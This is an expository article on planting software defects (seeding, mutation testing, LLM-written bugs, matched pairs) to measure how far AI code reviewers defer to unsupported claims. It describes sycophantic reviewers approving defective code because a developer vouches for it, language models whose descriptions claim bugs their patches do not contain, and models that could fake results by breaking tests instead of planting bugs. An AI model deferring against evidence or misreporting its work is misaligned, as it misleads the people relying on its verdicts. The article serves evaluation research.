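# Planted defects as ground truth for measuring deference in AI code judgment

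## Why testers break code on purpose, and what deference means

Software testers sometimes put defects into a working program on purpose. They record each change, so they know what is wrong with the program and where, and can count how many of the planted defects a test, a human inspector or an AI model finds. The technique dates from the early 1970s. Researchers have since also used it to study deference, which occurs when a reviewer's verdict on a piece of code follows what somebody has said about the code.

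Suppose that a courier company accepts parcels that weigh 20 kilograms or less. A developer writes this function to decide which parcels to take:

```python
def accepts(weight_kg):
    return weight_kg < 20
```

The function rejects a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms because its comparison uses `<` instead of `<=`. It gives the right answer for every other weight. The developer submits it with the note "I checked this, it is correct", and an AI reviewer approves it.

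The company can conclude very little from that approval. The reviewer may have overlooked the missing character, it may approve almost everything developers submit, or it might have rejected the function if it had come without the note. If the function had been correct, an approval based entirely on the note would have looked like good judgment. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know whether the code is correct without relying on the reviewer, and to see how the reviewer judges the same code when nobody vouches for it.

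A *specification* states what a program should do; here it is the company's rule about 20 kilograms. A *test suite* is a set of inputs paired with the outputs the program should give, which a computer can run automatically. An *oracle* is whatever testers use to decide whether a program's behaviour is right, usually a test suite, a reference program or the specification itself. Oracles are expensive. Jia and Harman's *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* describes checking outputs as often the costliest part of testing, and Aurigemma and Panko's *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that the only way to get an oracle for a complex spreadsheet may be to build another spreadsheet. Long use of a program is no substitute for an oracle. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) describes a line-ending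 converter that one of the chapter's authors used regularly and believed correct until work on the chapter exposed a real fault in it.

In *code review*, someone other than the author reads the code and either approves it or sends it back. Fagan described a strict early form, the inspection, in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1976, and reasoned that an error costs more to correct the later it is found. A *language-model reviewer* is an AI system, of the kind used in chatbots, that does the same job. It typically receives the specification, the code and any remarks by the developer as a single text, and returns a verdict.

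### Estimating how many bugs remain

Natural defects, which a person or a model introduced unintentionally, are hard to use for grading because nobody has a complete list of them. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that AI coding agents find, uses 2,445 bugs that software maintainers eventually fixed. The code originally contained at least that many bugs, but the data put no upper limit on the total. A reviewer who flags a line outside such a list may be wrong, or may have found a bug that the maintainers never noticed. A tester who plants a defect at least knows that this particular fault is there.

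In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg proposed planting defects in programs, which he called "bebugging". He borrowed the idea from SAGE, the American air-defence system, whose operators spent eight hours at a stretch watching radar screens for events that almost never happened. The system put artificial aircraft on the screens to keep the operators alert and, because it controlled these targets, could also work out how well each operator was doing. Weinberg wanted a similar system for programmers, which would insert random errors, record their location and nature, and conceal them. The rate at which a programmer found these errors would indicate the rate at which they were finding unknown ones. He hoped that this would cure overconfidence, since the programmer would know for certain that the program contained errors and that somebody else had put them there.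 He also admitted that nobody can imitate a real bug as well as a radar system can imitate an aircraft, a weakness the method still has.

Weinberg was interested in the programmer. Harlan Mills of IBM, in 1972, turned the technique on the program and used it to estimate how many bugs were left. As Aurigemma and Panko describe the procedure, one member of a testing team plants errors and another tries to find them. The share of planted defects that the second person finds then serves as an estimate of the share of natural defects found:

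total natural defects = planted defects × natural defects found / planted defects found

Suppose the first tester plants 20 defects, and the second finds 15 of them and 30 natural ones. The estimate is 20 × 30 / 15 = 40 natural defects in all, so about 10 remain unfound.

The same reasoning can give a level of confidence that a program has no natural defects. A tester plants S defects and searches until all of them are found. If no natural defect has been found by then, *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives the confidence that there are none as S/(S + 1). With 20 planted defects, this is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. This is because a single natural defect, if it were as easy to find as the planted ones, would have only one chance in 21 of being found last.

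Both calculations assume that natural defects are as easy to find as planted ones. In the first example, the searcher found 75 per cent of the planted defects. If natural defects are only half as easy to find, the searcher found 37.5 per cent of them, so the 30 found come from a total of 80. That leaves 50, five times the original estimate, and the tester could not detect the mistake from the counts. Chance also matters with so few planted defects. A standard 95 per cent interval around 15 out of 20 runs from roughly 53 to 89 per cent, which would put the total number of natural defects anywhere between about 34 and 57. Planting more defects would narrow that range, but it would not correct the error if the planted defects were too easy to find.

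*Fault-Based Testing* compares estimating natural defects from planted ones to counting fish. If wardens tag and release 1,000 chub, and fishermen later report catching 50 tagged and 300 untagged chub, the wardens can infer that the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. They cannot use the tagged chub to count the trout unless trout are just as easy to catch. Likewise, testers cannot use planted defects to count natural ones unless both are equally easy to find. The wardens could solve this by tagging some trout, but testers cannot do the same with natural defects, because a defect they have already found is no longer unknown to them.

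The evidence suggests that planted errors differ from natural ones. In their 1997 survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May concluded that artificial errors are generally much easier to find than inherent ones. If so, seeding underestimates how many errors remain and leaves the tester too optimistic. Aurigemma and Panko cite work from 1998 in which seeding gave good estimates of the remaining easy errors but poor estimates of the hard ones. They suspect that people tend to plant faults that are simple to define and manage, and may never think of some kinds that occur naturally.

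Their own experiment used spreadsheets with natural errors, which business students had made while building an income statement from a written description. Human inspectors did about as well on these errors as inspectors in earlier studies had done on planted ones. Two automatic checking tools were almost useless, although some tools in an earlier study had flagged around 80 per cent of the planted errors. The comparison is loose because the tools were different, but it suggests that the gap between planted and natural defects may depend on who or what is looking for them. If so, no single correction factor would fix the estimate.

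One way around the difficulty is to plant defects that somebody once made by accident. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two experiments by Briand and colleagues on four requirements documents. The researchers put 15 to 29 defects back into each document, using ones that had arisen during writing or had come to light in later development, then asked professionals to inspect the documents. The planted defects are realistic and their number is known, but this method leaves out any defect that nobody ever found.

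Seeding is now one of several ways to estimate how many defects remain in software. Others include statistical models of how failures accumulate and comparisons of what independent inspectors find. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) objects to all these methods, arguing that a decision to release software should depend on the chance that a user will encounter a defect, which a defect count does not provide.

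### Mutation testing and the mutation score

Mutation testing uses planted defects to judge the tests. Offutt and Untch, in *Mutation 2000*, trace it to a term paper that Richard Lipton wrote for a class in 1971, and name DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, as the usual founding reference. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change that follows a fixed rule. Each altered copy is a *mutant*, and the rule is a *mutation operator*. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. If at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program, the test suite has *killed* the mutant. The proportion killed is the mutation score:

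mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original and so contain no defect, drop out of the count.

The correct version of the parcel function has the comparison `weight_kg <= 20`, and replacing `<=` with each of the other five comparison operators (`<`, `>`, `>=`, `==` and `!=`) produces five mutants. Suppose the test suite has two tests, one checking that the function accepts a parcel of 5 kilograms and one checking that it refuses a parcel of 30. These tests kill four of the mutants, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The mutant that survives is the version with `<`, which is the function the developer submitted. Adding a test that the function accepts a parcel of exactly 20 kilograms kills this mutant too and raises the score to 1.

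*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) concluded that a program with a perfect score is either correct or "pathological", meaning that its author was not a competent programmer with a good understanding of the task. A perfect score therefore does not prove a program correct. The 1978 paper had added the coupling effect, the observation that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover complex ones too. Both ideas concern the relation between small artificial faults and real ones, which also caused problems for the seeding estimate.

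### From grading tests to grading reviewers

Mutation testing changes the program and keeps the tests fixed. Panichella and Liem (2021) make this point in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* to insist that the method evaluates the tests. Offutt and Untch even call the actual testing of the software a side effect. A study of deference keeps this arrangement but replaces the test suite with a reviewer. This substitution has precedents. Weinberg had meant to evaluate people, and according to *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements*, practitioners use Mills's model to check on the experts who test code for security. Zhu and colleagues count it as an advantage of seeding that it can evaluate any method of looking for faults, including methods that never run the program.

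Unlike a test suite, a reviewer reads the note that accompanies the code. The test with the 20-kilogram parcel fails whatever the developer wrote in it. *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance* (DeMillo, 1980) set out a procedure for buying software that keeps the seller's opinion out of the assessment. The vendor gives an impartial evaluator the program and test cases as evidence that it works. The evaluator scores the test cases by their ability to kill mutants, so the vendor's assertion that the program works adds nothing to the score. Either side can repeat the calculation, and the customer then decides.

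In a deference study, a *claim* is a statement, shown to the reviewer, that the code is right or wrong, without any new evidence about the code. "I checked this, it is correct" is a claim, while the printed output of a test run is evidence because it records something the program did. The *neutral condition* is the same review task without a claim. *Deference* is the change a claim causes in a reviewer's verdicts on the same code.

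The definition makes deference a matter of cause and effect, so a wrong verdict alone does not establish it. According to Aurigemma and Panko, software engineers detect only 40 to 60 per cent of errors on average. A reviewer in that range will approve a great deal of defective code even without any assurance that it is correct. To see what effect the assurance has, a tester can use a *matched pair*, which is a correct program and a defective version of it. The reviewer judges both against the same specification. The table gives the verdicts that four imaginary reviewers might reach on the two versions of the parcel function.

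| Reviewer | Correct version, no claim | Defective version, no claim | Correct version, "it is correct" | Defective version, "it is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the defect and relies on the code | approves | rejects | approves | rejects |
| Cannot see the defect | approves | approves | approves | approves |
| Rejects nearly everything | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Sees the defect but defers | approves | rejects | approves | approves |

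Only the deferential reviewer changes its verdict when the developer vouches for the code, and it does so only on the defective version. On the correct version it gives the same answers as the careful reviewer, so a study that used only correct code and truthful developers would miss the deference. A reviewer that approves everything out of habit would give the same verdicts as one that cannot see the defect. To tell the two apart, a tester needs other pairs with more obvious defects, which the habitual approver will also let through.

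A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one changed verdict may be an accident. Testers therefore measure rates over many programs. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of defective programs that a reviewer calls correct, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct programs that it calls defective. A reviewer that accepts 40 per cent of defective programs with or without an assurance is poor but shows no sign of deference. One that accepts 10 per cent in the neutral condition and 25 per cent when the developer vouches for the code is deferential, even though it accepts fewer defective programs in both conditions. Deference can also cause false rejections, as when a reviewer rejects a correct function because a colleague wrongly says it has a bug.

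Deferring to the developer makes a reviewer more accurate if the developer is usually right and the reviewer cannot tell what the code does. But the company wanted a second opinion, and to the extent that the verdict follows the developer's note, it only repeats the developer's opinion. In the parcel example, the reviewer has no good reason to defer, because the specification and two lines of code settle the question.

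Whether planted defects resemble natural ones is an old worry, but a deference study requires a different kind of resemblance than Mills did. Mills needed the two kinds to be equally easy to find. A deference study compares a reviewer with itself on the same code, so it can tolerate some difference in difficulty, but claims must affect verdicts on planted defects about as much as they affect verdicts on natural ones. That could fail if the planted defects are too obvious, since a reviewer that sees a glaring fault has little reason to believe an assurance that the code is correct, and the study would then understate deference. Defects that are too obscure also hide deference, because a reviewer that already approves the defective program in the neutral condition has no correct rejection for an assurance to overturn.

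Language model researchers use the related term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to side with its user against the evidence. Deferring to a user's false claim about code is one form of it. Deference also includes accepting a false claim from another source, such as a colleague whose approval appears in the review record or another AI system that has already passed the code. Sycophancy extends well beyond code, to conversations about matters that have no test suite.

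## Ways of planting a defect

The five main ways to turn a correct program into a defective one are to apply a fixed rule, ask a language model to add a bug, change a requirement and rewrite the program to match, delete something the program needs, and bring back a previously fixed fault. These methods differ in how much work they take and in the defects they can produce. Several also leave clues that let a reviewer spot the defective version without working out what the code does.

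A slightly longer function from the courier company can illustrate all five. According to its specification, each parcel costs 4 euros, plus 3 euros if it weighs more than 5 kilograms. If any parcel weighs more than 20 kilograms, the courier refuses the whole shipment and the function returns `None`. A shipment of ten parcels or more gets 10 per cent off, and an empty shipment costs nothing.

```python
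def shipment_price(weights_kg):
    """Return the price in euros, or None if the courier refuses."""
    total = 0
    for weight in weights_kg:
        if weight > 20:
            return None
        total += 4
        if weight > 5:
            total += 3
    # Ten parcels or more earn a 10 per cent discount.
    if len(weights_kg) >= 10:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

A *patch* is a set of changes to a program. Programmers usually write it as a *diff*, in which a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one.

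### Fixed rules

The oldest method uses the mutation operators of mutation testing. Three common ones give these results:

| Operator | Change | Shipment that exposes it | Correct result | Mutant's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped comparison | `weight > 20` becomes `weight >= 20` | one parcel of 20 kg | 7 euros | refused |
| Off-by-one | `>= 10` becomes `>= 11` | ten parcels of 1 kg | 36 euros | 40 euros |
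| Deleted statement | `total += 4` disappears | one parcel of 1 kg | 4 euros | 0 euros |

A tool can plant defects using only the source code and a list of operators, which are rules for changing code. *SWE-Hub* (2026), by the Qianfan Team at Baidu, describes a system that does this in software projects to create exercises for AI coding agents. The system has 13 operators, including ones that swap the two branches of a condition, shuffle statements or strip out error handling. It parses the code into its grammatical parts, looks for a place where an operator fits, and checks that the operator makes sense there (one about loops needs a function with a loop). It then replaces the exact characters and runs the project's tests, keeping the changed code only if at least one test that used to pass now fails.

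The system's record of a defect contains the original version of the project, the patch that adds the defect and the patch that removes it. It also lists the tests that the defect breaks and the tests that still pass. Most of the computing time goes into running tests, and making the change takes almost none.

Each rule changes code in one place, regardless of the program's purpose. The Qianfan Team concedes that flipping a comparison is often a trivial change, and that local edits don't reproduce failures whose cause is far from their symptoms. A rule might produce the same code as a programmer who misread the specification, but only by chance.

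### Bugs written by a language model

A tester can also ask a language model for a realistic bug. In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in six Java projects. They recorded which functions an existing test ran, so that the model would plant its bug where the test could reach it. They gave the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the list of these functions, some candidate places for the bug, a description of the kind of bug they wanted and a command that runs the test. The description also ruled out crude solutions. For example, when asked to invert a guard (a condition that decides which cases may proceed), the model could not simply delete the condition or make it always true.

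Seven general rules applied to every bug. The model had to:

1. change what the program's own code does, and not just its formatting;
2. run the given command exactly as written;
3. leave the tests alone unless the task allowed otherwise;
4. leave build files and configuration alone;
5. keep the public interface, meaning the way other code calls the program's functions;
6. keep the edit small, realistic and in the project's style;
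7. never report success if nothing had changed or if the command failed for an unrelated reason.

Without the rules about tests, commands and build files, the model could make the command fail by, for instance, breaking the test instead of planting a bug. In one planted defect, from a project called Dubbo, the model inverted a check that a table of parameters was not empty, so the function returned nothing for lookups that should have succeeded.

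In the shipment function, a model might move the weight check out of the loop:

```diff
     total = 0
+    if max(weights_kg) > 20:
+        return None
     for weight in weights_kg:
-        if weight > 20:
-            return None
         total += 4
```

This edit looks like a harmless simplification, and the function still gives the right answer for every shipment that contains a parcel. On an empty shipment, it crashes instead of returning 0 because Python's `max` has nothing to compare. The edit satisfies the seven rules if the given command tests an empty shipment.

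Qi and colleagues' software then checked that the model had changed the program's own code, that the change roughly matched the requested type of bug, and that the test passed on the original and exposed the bug in the altered version. About 63 per cent of candidates passed these checks. The 1,300 finished cases cost about $16,500, or roughly $12.70 each, including failed attempts and some later rewriting of the code around the bugs. OpenAI has also paid people to plant bugs by hand.

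The model also generates an explanation of where the bug is, why it is there, how it works and why the edit looks plausible. This explanation is more informative than the name of a mutation operator, but the test confirms only part of it. The collection covers only ten types of bug, all of which cause a failure that a test can reproduce reliably, so it contains no code that is merely slow. Inverted guards make up 688 of the 1,300 cases because the researchers used that type to study other factors. A random sample of the cases would therefore mostly measure how reviewers handle inverted guards.

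A model limited to small local edits will not produce faults that span several files. To plant such faults, the Qianfan Team uses a separate AI agent. The agent looks for code that other parts of the project depend on, picks a plausible motive for changing it, such as speed or simplicity, and rewrites a whole block in a way that breaks something those parts rely on.

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) have an agent plant bugs in programs that train machine-learning models, and tell it how many files and lines to change. They accept the result if the program crashes or if its score drops by more than three standard deviations of the normal variation between runs. Some edits in a large patch have no effect, so they also apply each edit separately to the clean program and record which ones lower the score. The hardest programs contain up to 60 bugs. That suits a repair exercise but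 would work poorly for a study of deference, because a reviewer who notices any one of the bugs has a good reason to reject the program.

Filtering by tests also biases the collection towards bugs that tests can catch. The Qianfan Team calls this the "Verification Coverage Paradox", because the most severe and subtle bugs may be the hardest to certify. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model write wrong patches that pass a project's existing tests. Three language models then vote on whether each patch behaves differently from the correct one. These defects are subtler, but at first only the models' votes support the label "defective".

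### Changing the requirement first

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the requirements instead of the code. It uses enhancement proposals, documents in which open-source developers describe a feature before they build it. The researchers alter one section of a proposal, and a language model then modifies the correct program to match. The resulting program does not meet the original proposal.

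For the shipment function, a tester might change "the courier refuses the whole shipment" to "the courier leaves that parcel out". The program then changes as follows:

```diff
-    """Return the price in euros, or None if the courier refuses."""
+    """Return the price in euros, leaving out parcels over 20 kg."""
     total = 0
     for weight in weights_kg:
         if weight > 20:
-            return None
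+            continue
```

The courier should refuse a shipment with parcels of 25 and 3 kilograms, but the function now prices it at 4 euros. The code matches its own description, so a reviewer can find the fault only by comparing it with the specification. A programmer who misread the specification might have written the same code.

Of the 1,688 mutants Peng and colleagues kept, 1,205 implement a specific requirement incorrectly, for example by using the wrong default value or limit. Another 325 change the program's structure or the order of its steps, for example by calling an old implementation instead of the new one. The remaining 158 leave out a feature.

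Each mutant's record identifies the section and requirement that the mutant violates, describes the correct and altered behaviour, gives a concrete situation in which they differ, and explains why the difference breaks the requirement. The researchers wanted a person to be able to judge a mutant from this record without relying on a failed test. This mattered because the projects' original tests for the new features killed only 1,031 of the mutants, or 61 per cent. Human experts and language models reviewed the candidates, which makes the method more expensive than relying on tests alone.

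In *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) use a version of the idea that takes less effort, on short programming exercises. They hide one word of an exercise's description at a time and use the language model BERT to predict a replacement. GPT-3.5 then writes a function from the altered description. One exercise is to write a function that sorts the values at the even positions of a list. When BERT replaced "even" with "odd", GPT-3.5 wrote a function that sorted the values at the odd positions.

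The researchers obtained 2,357 functions from 29 exercises. Of these functions, 2,144 compiled and 1,524 failed at least one test. They had selected exercises for which every method in their comparison produced at least five killable mutants, so the yield would probably be lower on other exercises.

This version is less suitable for making matched pairs because GPT-3.5 writes each function from scratch. The result differs from the correct function by about 69 tokens (words and symbols) on average, and most of these may be unrelated to the fault. A tool that replaces single tokens changed only 1.3 on average.

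The change to the description may also fail to explain the fault. In another mutant of the sorting exercise, BERT changed only a 6 to a 2 in a worked example, but GPT-3.5 wrote a function that copies values from the even positions into the odd ones. The changed digit does not explain that fault, and the model may have made a mistake. A tester who recorded only the changed digit would therefore not know what was wrong with the program. Peng and colleagues avoid both problems by editing the correct program and documenting how its behaviour changes.

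Changing the requirements cannot produce a defect in behavior the requirements never mention. For example, the shipment specification does not cover negative weights, and the correct function charges 4 euros for a parcel of −3 kilograms. A careful reviewer might object, but the objection applies equally to both versions of a matched pair. The other methods have the same limitation, since each needs a standard by which the defective version is wrong and the correct one is right. Bad design is difficult to plant for a similar reason. A function can be hard to maintain and still meet its whole specification, so no test or sentence in the specification would show that it is defective.

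### Leaving something out

A tester can also delete the code that carries out one requirement:

```diff
-    # Ten parcels or more earn a 10 per cent discount.
-    if len(weights_kg) >= 10:
-        total = total * 0.9
     return total
```

Ten parcels of 1 kilogram now cost 40 euros instead of 36, although every remaining line is correct. To find this defect, a reviewer has to check the code against the specification and notice that the discount is missing.

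Some of the Qianfan Team's fixed rules delete a whole loop, condition or method. Because these rules follow the grammar of the programming language, they may delete half a feature or parts of several. Peng and colleagues instead remove the behaviour that belongs to one section of the proposal and keep whatever the rest of the program needs. Their record has to name the missing requirement because there is no faulty line to point to.

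Deletion is easy when the code for a requirement is all in one place, as it is here. In a larger program that code may be spread over many files, and removing it carelessly can stop the program from running, which any reviewer would notice. Deletion also creates gaps only in cases that the correct version handles. Programmers may be more likely to miss rare cases that nobody thought of, including whoever wrote the correct version.

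### Restoring an old fault

Most software projects keep a history of every change, which lets a tester undo a fix and bring the old fault back. Suppose that `shipment_price` once returned 0 for a refused shipment, so that customers could book it for free, until a developer corrected the line. Undoing the correction gives:

```diff
         if weight > 20:
-            return None
+            return 0
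```

Real fixes often include changes unrelated to the defect. If the developer had also renamed a variable from `price` to `total`, undoing the whole change would alter six lines, only one of which matters. *SemGuard* (2025) pairs a user's wrong and correct answers to the same programming problem, and keeps pairs whose similarity score is above 0.9. In one example, the first difference between the two answers is a renamed variable, and the second is the changed condition that causes the fault. When several lines differ, *SemGuard* uses a language model to choose which one to label as the fault, so the recorded location could be wrong.

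A restored fault is a natural defect that the tester has planted again, and the corrected program serves as its twin. The record is the fix and any bug report or test that came with it. Qi and colleagues compared their planted bugs with 700 historical ones, matched by project and size of edit. They excluded changes that only reorganised code, added features or altered formatting.

No model has to invent a defect, so the main work is finding suitable fixes and separating them from unrelated changes. As in Briand and colleagues' experiments, only faults that somebody found are available. A language model may also have seen a public fix during training, which Qi and colleagues give as a reason to plant new bugs. In a deference study, a reviewer that remembered the fix might resist a false assurance without understanding the code.

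Testers can also obtain natural defects without a project history by collecting the failures of models that write code, as *RTLReviewBench* (2026) does for hardware designs. The Qianfan Team produces them on demand by hiding the body of a working function, asking a language model to write it again, and keeping the new version if it fails the tests. Since nobody asked the model for a bug, any mistake it makes is a natural defect, though the tester must work out what the mistake is.

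### Clues that give the defect away

A planted defect can leave traces of the planting. The off-by-one mutant of the shipment function contains these lines:

```python
    # Ten parcels or more earn a 10 per cent discount.
    if len(weights_kg) >= 11:
```

A reviewer can reject this version without reading the specification, because the comment and the code disagree. If a tool deleted the discount but left its comment, the comment would describe code that no longer exists. Names can become outdated too. In the sorting function that Hamidi and colleagues obtained by changing "even" to "odd", a list called `evenValues` holds the values from the odd positions. A change of style, such as missing spaces or a helper function in a project that otherwise has none, can also reveal where someone edited the code.

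Code with natural defects sometimes has outdated comments and names too. In an experiment, though, these clues appear only in the defective versions, so a reviewer can score well by looking for them. They also make the defect more obvious, which can hide deference.

Another problem is that language models may justify their edits in code comments, as the agents that planted bugs for Wu and colleagues did. In a deference study, a comment such as "simpler check, same behaviour" would add a claim that the defective code is correct, even in the neutral condition, so the measured effect of adding a developer's note might be too small. The Qianfan Team tells its model not to write comments that reveal the bug, but this instruction still allows comments that make the bug look reasonable.

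Qi and colleagues tested whether language models notice signs that a bug was planted. They showed two models pairs of patches, one containing a planted bug and the other a historical one, and asked which looked more realistic. The models did little better than chance. The researchers then added unnecessary helper functions, redundant wrappers or unnatural comments to 100 of the planted patches. With these additions, one model picked the historical patch in 92 per cent of its judgments and the other in 84.5 per cent. The models could evidently recognise conspicuous signs of planting, so a tester has to remove them.

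The simplest precaution is to delete comments from both versions, or to keep only those that are true of both. Changing "Ten" to "Eleven" in the mutant's comment would remove the contradiction but give the reviewer a false statement of the requirement. The tester can also run both versions through the same automatic formatter and replace any name that fits only one of them. Qi and colleagues standardised the formatting and the amount of surrounding code, and hid the labels and the information about who had changed what. The task description needs checking too. The Qianfan Team, which gives its coding agents a bug report to work from, rejects any report that names the altered function as the cause or suggests a fix.

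None of this hides the fact that somebody has edited the defective version. The problem is greatest when the reviewer sees a patch instead of a whole program. If the correct version is simply the original, its patch is empty, and a reviewer that rejects every change will get a perfect score. The tester therefore makes a harmless edit to the correct version too. For the bug that moved the weight check out of the loop, the two versions could contain these lines:

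```python
if max(weights_kg, default=0) > 20:   # correct version
if max(weights_kg) > 20:              # defective version
```

The labels after the `#` are for the tester, and the reviewer does not see them. Both versions now move the check, and both look like an attempt to simplify the function. In the correct version, `default=0` makes `max` return 0 for an empty shipment, so the price is still zero. A reviewer can tell the two apart only by working out what happens when there are no parcels.

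Harmless edits can come from research with other purposes. Yu and colleagues label some of their model-written patches as equivalent to the correct one, and use them to find tests that are too strict. The edits that had no effect on the score in Wu and colleagues' programs are riskier, because an edit can be wrong without changing that score. Qi and colleagues designed a set of rewrites that add helper functions or pass values through extra containers while preserving a planted bug, but they do not require the rewrites to preserve everything else the original program did. A tester who applied one to a correct program could break it, and would then count a reviewer's justified rejection as an error.

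## Checking that the label is true

Planting a defect guarantees that the code changed, but not that the label "defective" is true. Both labels in a matched pair are true only if the original program met the specification and the change altered its behaviour in a way that breaks the specification.

Labels for the shipment function can be wrong in each of these ways. Changing `len(weights_kg) >= 10` to `len(weights_kg) > 9` does not affect the function's behavior, because the number of parcels is always a whole number. Changing `weight > 5` to `abs(weight) > 5` affects only parcels that weigh less than −5 kilograms, and the specification does not cover negative weights. If the original had wrongly refused parcels of exactly 20 kilograms, a tool that replaced `>=` with `>` would have fixed it, and the tester's labels for both versions would be wrong.

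Labeling a program correct also takes more evidence than labeling it defective. A single input on which the program breaks its specification proves that it is defective. Proving it correct requires a test of every possible input or a formal proof, and benchmarks rarely include either.

### Equivalent mutants

Equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original, can look like real defects. Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, found one in a game in which students altered Java programs by hand. Rewritten in Python, the change was:

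```diff
 def larger(a, b):
-    return a if a > b else b
+    return a if a >= b else b
```

The function returns the larger of two integers. When the integers are equal, the two versions return different variables that hold the same number. The same swap in the shipment function's weight limit causes a defect, so the name of the mutation operator is not enough to tell whether a mutant is equivalent.

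No tool can tell in every case whether a mutant is equivalent to the original code. For any program `p`, we can compare a function that runs `p` and then returns 1 with a mutant that runs `p` and then returns 2. The two behave alike only if `p` never finishes. A tool that always recognised equivalent mutants could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) notes that detecting equivalent mutants is a form of the general problem of program equivalence, which is undecidable.

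The difficulty of telling whether a mutant is equivalent to the original code matters less for a deference study than for mutation testing. Calculating a mutation score requires knowing how many of the surviving mutants are equivalent, whereas a tester building matched pairs can discard every mutant whose status is in doubt, although this loses some subtle defects. The tester may also have made a supposedly harmless edit to the correct version in a pair, and must then confirm that it is harmless.

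Estimates of the share of mutants that are equivalent vary widely. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite a range of 4 to 39 per cent. Straubinger and colleagues estimate 5.75 per cent for the 18,223 mutants in their game. Harman, Ritchey and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, found that 137 of 381 mutants written by a language model, or 36 per cent, were equivalent. Their sample contained only mutants that had passed the existing tests, which raises the share.

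In 93 of the 381 cases, the model had only inserted a comment, sometimes one describing the bug it was supposedly introducing. Yu and colleagues describe a similar case in the plotting library Matplotlib. The model's explanation described a broken distinction between major and minor grid lines, but its patch differed from the correct one only by a missing comment. A model's description of a planted bug is therefore no evidence that the bug exists.

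### Filters and their accuracy

The filter that takes the least work is to compile both versions and compare the results. If the compiled code is identical, the programs are equivalent. The method misses many equivalent mutants because a compiler simplifies code only in certain ways. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) reports that it finds about 30 per cent of them. In Straubinger and colleagues' Java programs, it found 16.7 per cent, or 41.5 per cent when they first ran an optimiser on the compiled code. Even with the optimiser, the method did not detect that the two ways of picking the larger integer were equivalent. Shu and colleagues report very low scores for compiler comparison, but they counted every pair that failed to compile as a mistake.

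A test shows that a mutant behaves differently from the original if it reliably passes on the original and fails on the mutant. If the expected output also follows from the specification, the mutant is defective. Surviving the tests does not prove that a mutant is equivalent, although researchers sometimes treat it as proof. *Cerebro* (2021), a study of how to select mutants, assumed that all mutants surviving both the developers' tests and automatically generated ones were equivalent. In Straubinger and colleagues' game, 1,628 mutants survived more than 11,000 tests. Their estimate of 5.75 per cent corresponds to about 1,050 equivalent mutants, so roughly a third of the survivors behaved differently on some untested input.

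People are slow and unreliable judges of the remaining cases. Straubinger and colleagues cite one study in which each mutant took 15 minutes to classify, and another that spent six person-months on 1,230 mutants. In their own game, a player whose mutant had survived could concede that it was equivalent or submit a test that killed it. Players conceded 1,000 times, and 658 of those mutants were not equivalent, though some players may just have wanted to get on with the game. In an older experiment with Cobol programs, competent programmers classified 80 per cent of mutants correctly but mistook a third of the equivalent ones for real changes. That mistake is the harmful one here, because it leaves a correct program in the set labelled "defective".

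Language models have improved greatly at recognising equivalent mutants. Shu and colleagues tested 13 models on pairs of Java and C functions. Their score combines the share of equivalent mutants a model finds with how often it is right when it labels a mutant equivalent, and averages the result with the same score for non-equivalent mutants. Small models trained for the task scored 87 per cent on Java and 92 per cent on C. GPT-4, which was only prompted, scored 54 per cent on Java and 19 per cent on C, but this was a version from 2023.

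*SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 4,500 pairs of short Python programs, half of them equivalent. The best model, Qwen3-235B, classified 99.7 per cent of the pairs correctly when told to reason step by step, and about 86 per cent without that instruction. The weakest, GPT-4.1-nano, labelled nearly every pair different, so it was right about only 11.6 per cent of the equivalent pairs. The pairs come from introductory exercises and cover only nine kinds of edit, so these results probably overstate how accurate the models would be on larger programs.

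A correct verdict may also rest on poor understanding. Saghatchian and colleagues found that Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.7 per cent of their pairs correctly, but identified which edit had changed a program's behaviour only 54.4 per cent of the time. A tester can guard against this by asking the judge for an input on which the two versions differ and running both versions on it.

Simple filters can catch many of the equivalent mutants that a model misses. Harman and colleagues' judge found only 47 per cent of the equivalent mutants when they counted its "unsure" answers as "equivalent". Of the 277 mutants it let through, 72 (26 per cent) were equivalent. Adding a step that discarded identical code and ignored comments raised the share of equivalent mutants found to 96 per cent, and 95 per cent of the mutants discarded by the combined filter were equivalent. They do not credit the model with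 this success, since most of the mutants were easy to judge. A human assessor had to think hard about only 10 of the 381.

### Tests that are too weak or too strict

Projects' own tests often miss defects that a thorough search would find. Yu and colleagues developed the SWE-ABS system to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an AI agent must resolve a reported issue in a Python project. Each task comes with a reference patch, the fix the project's developers accepted.

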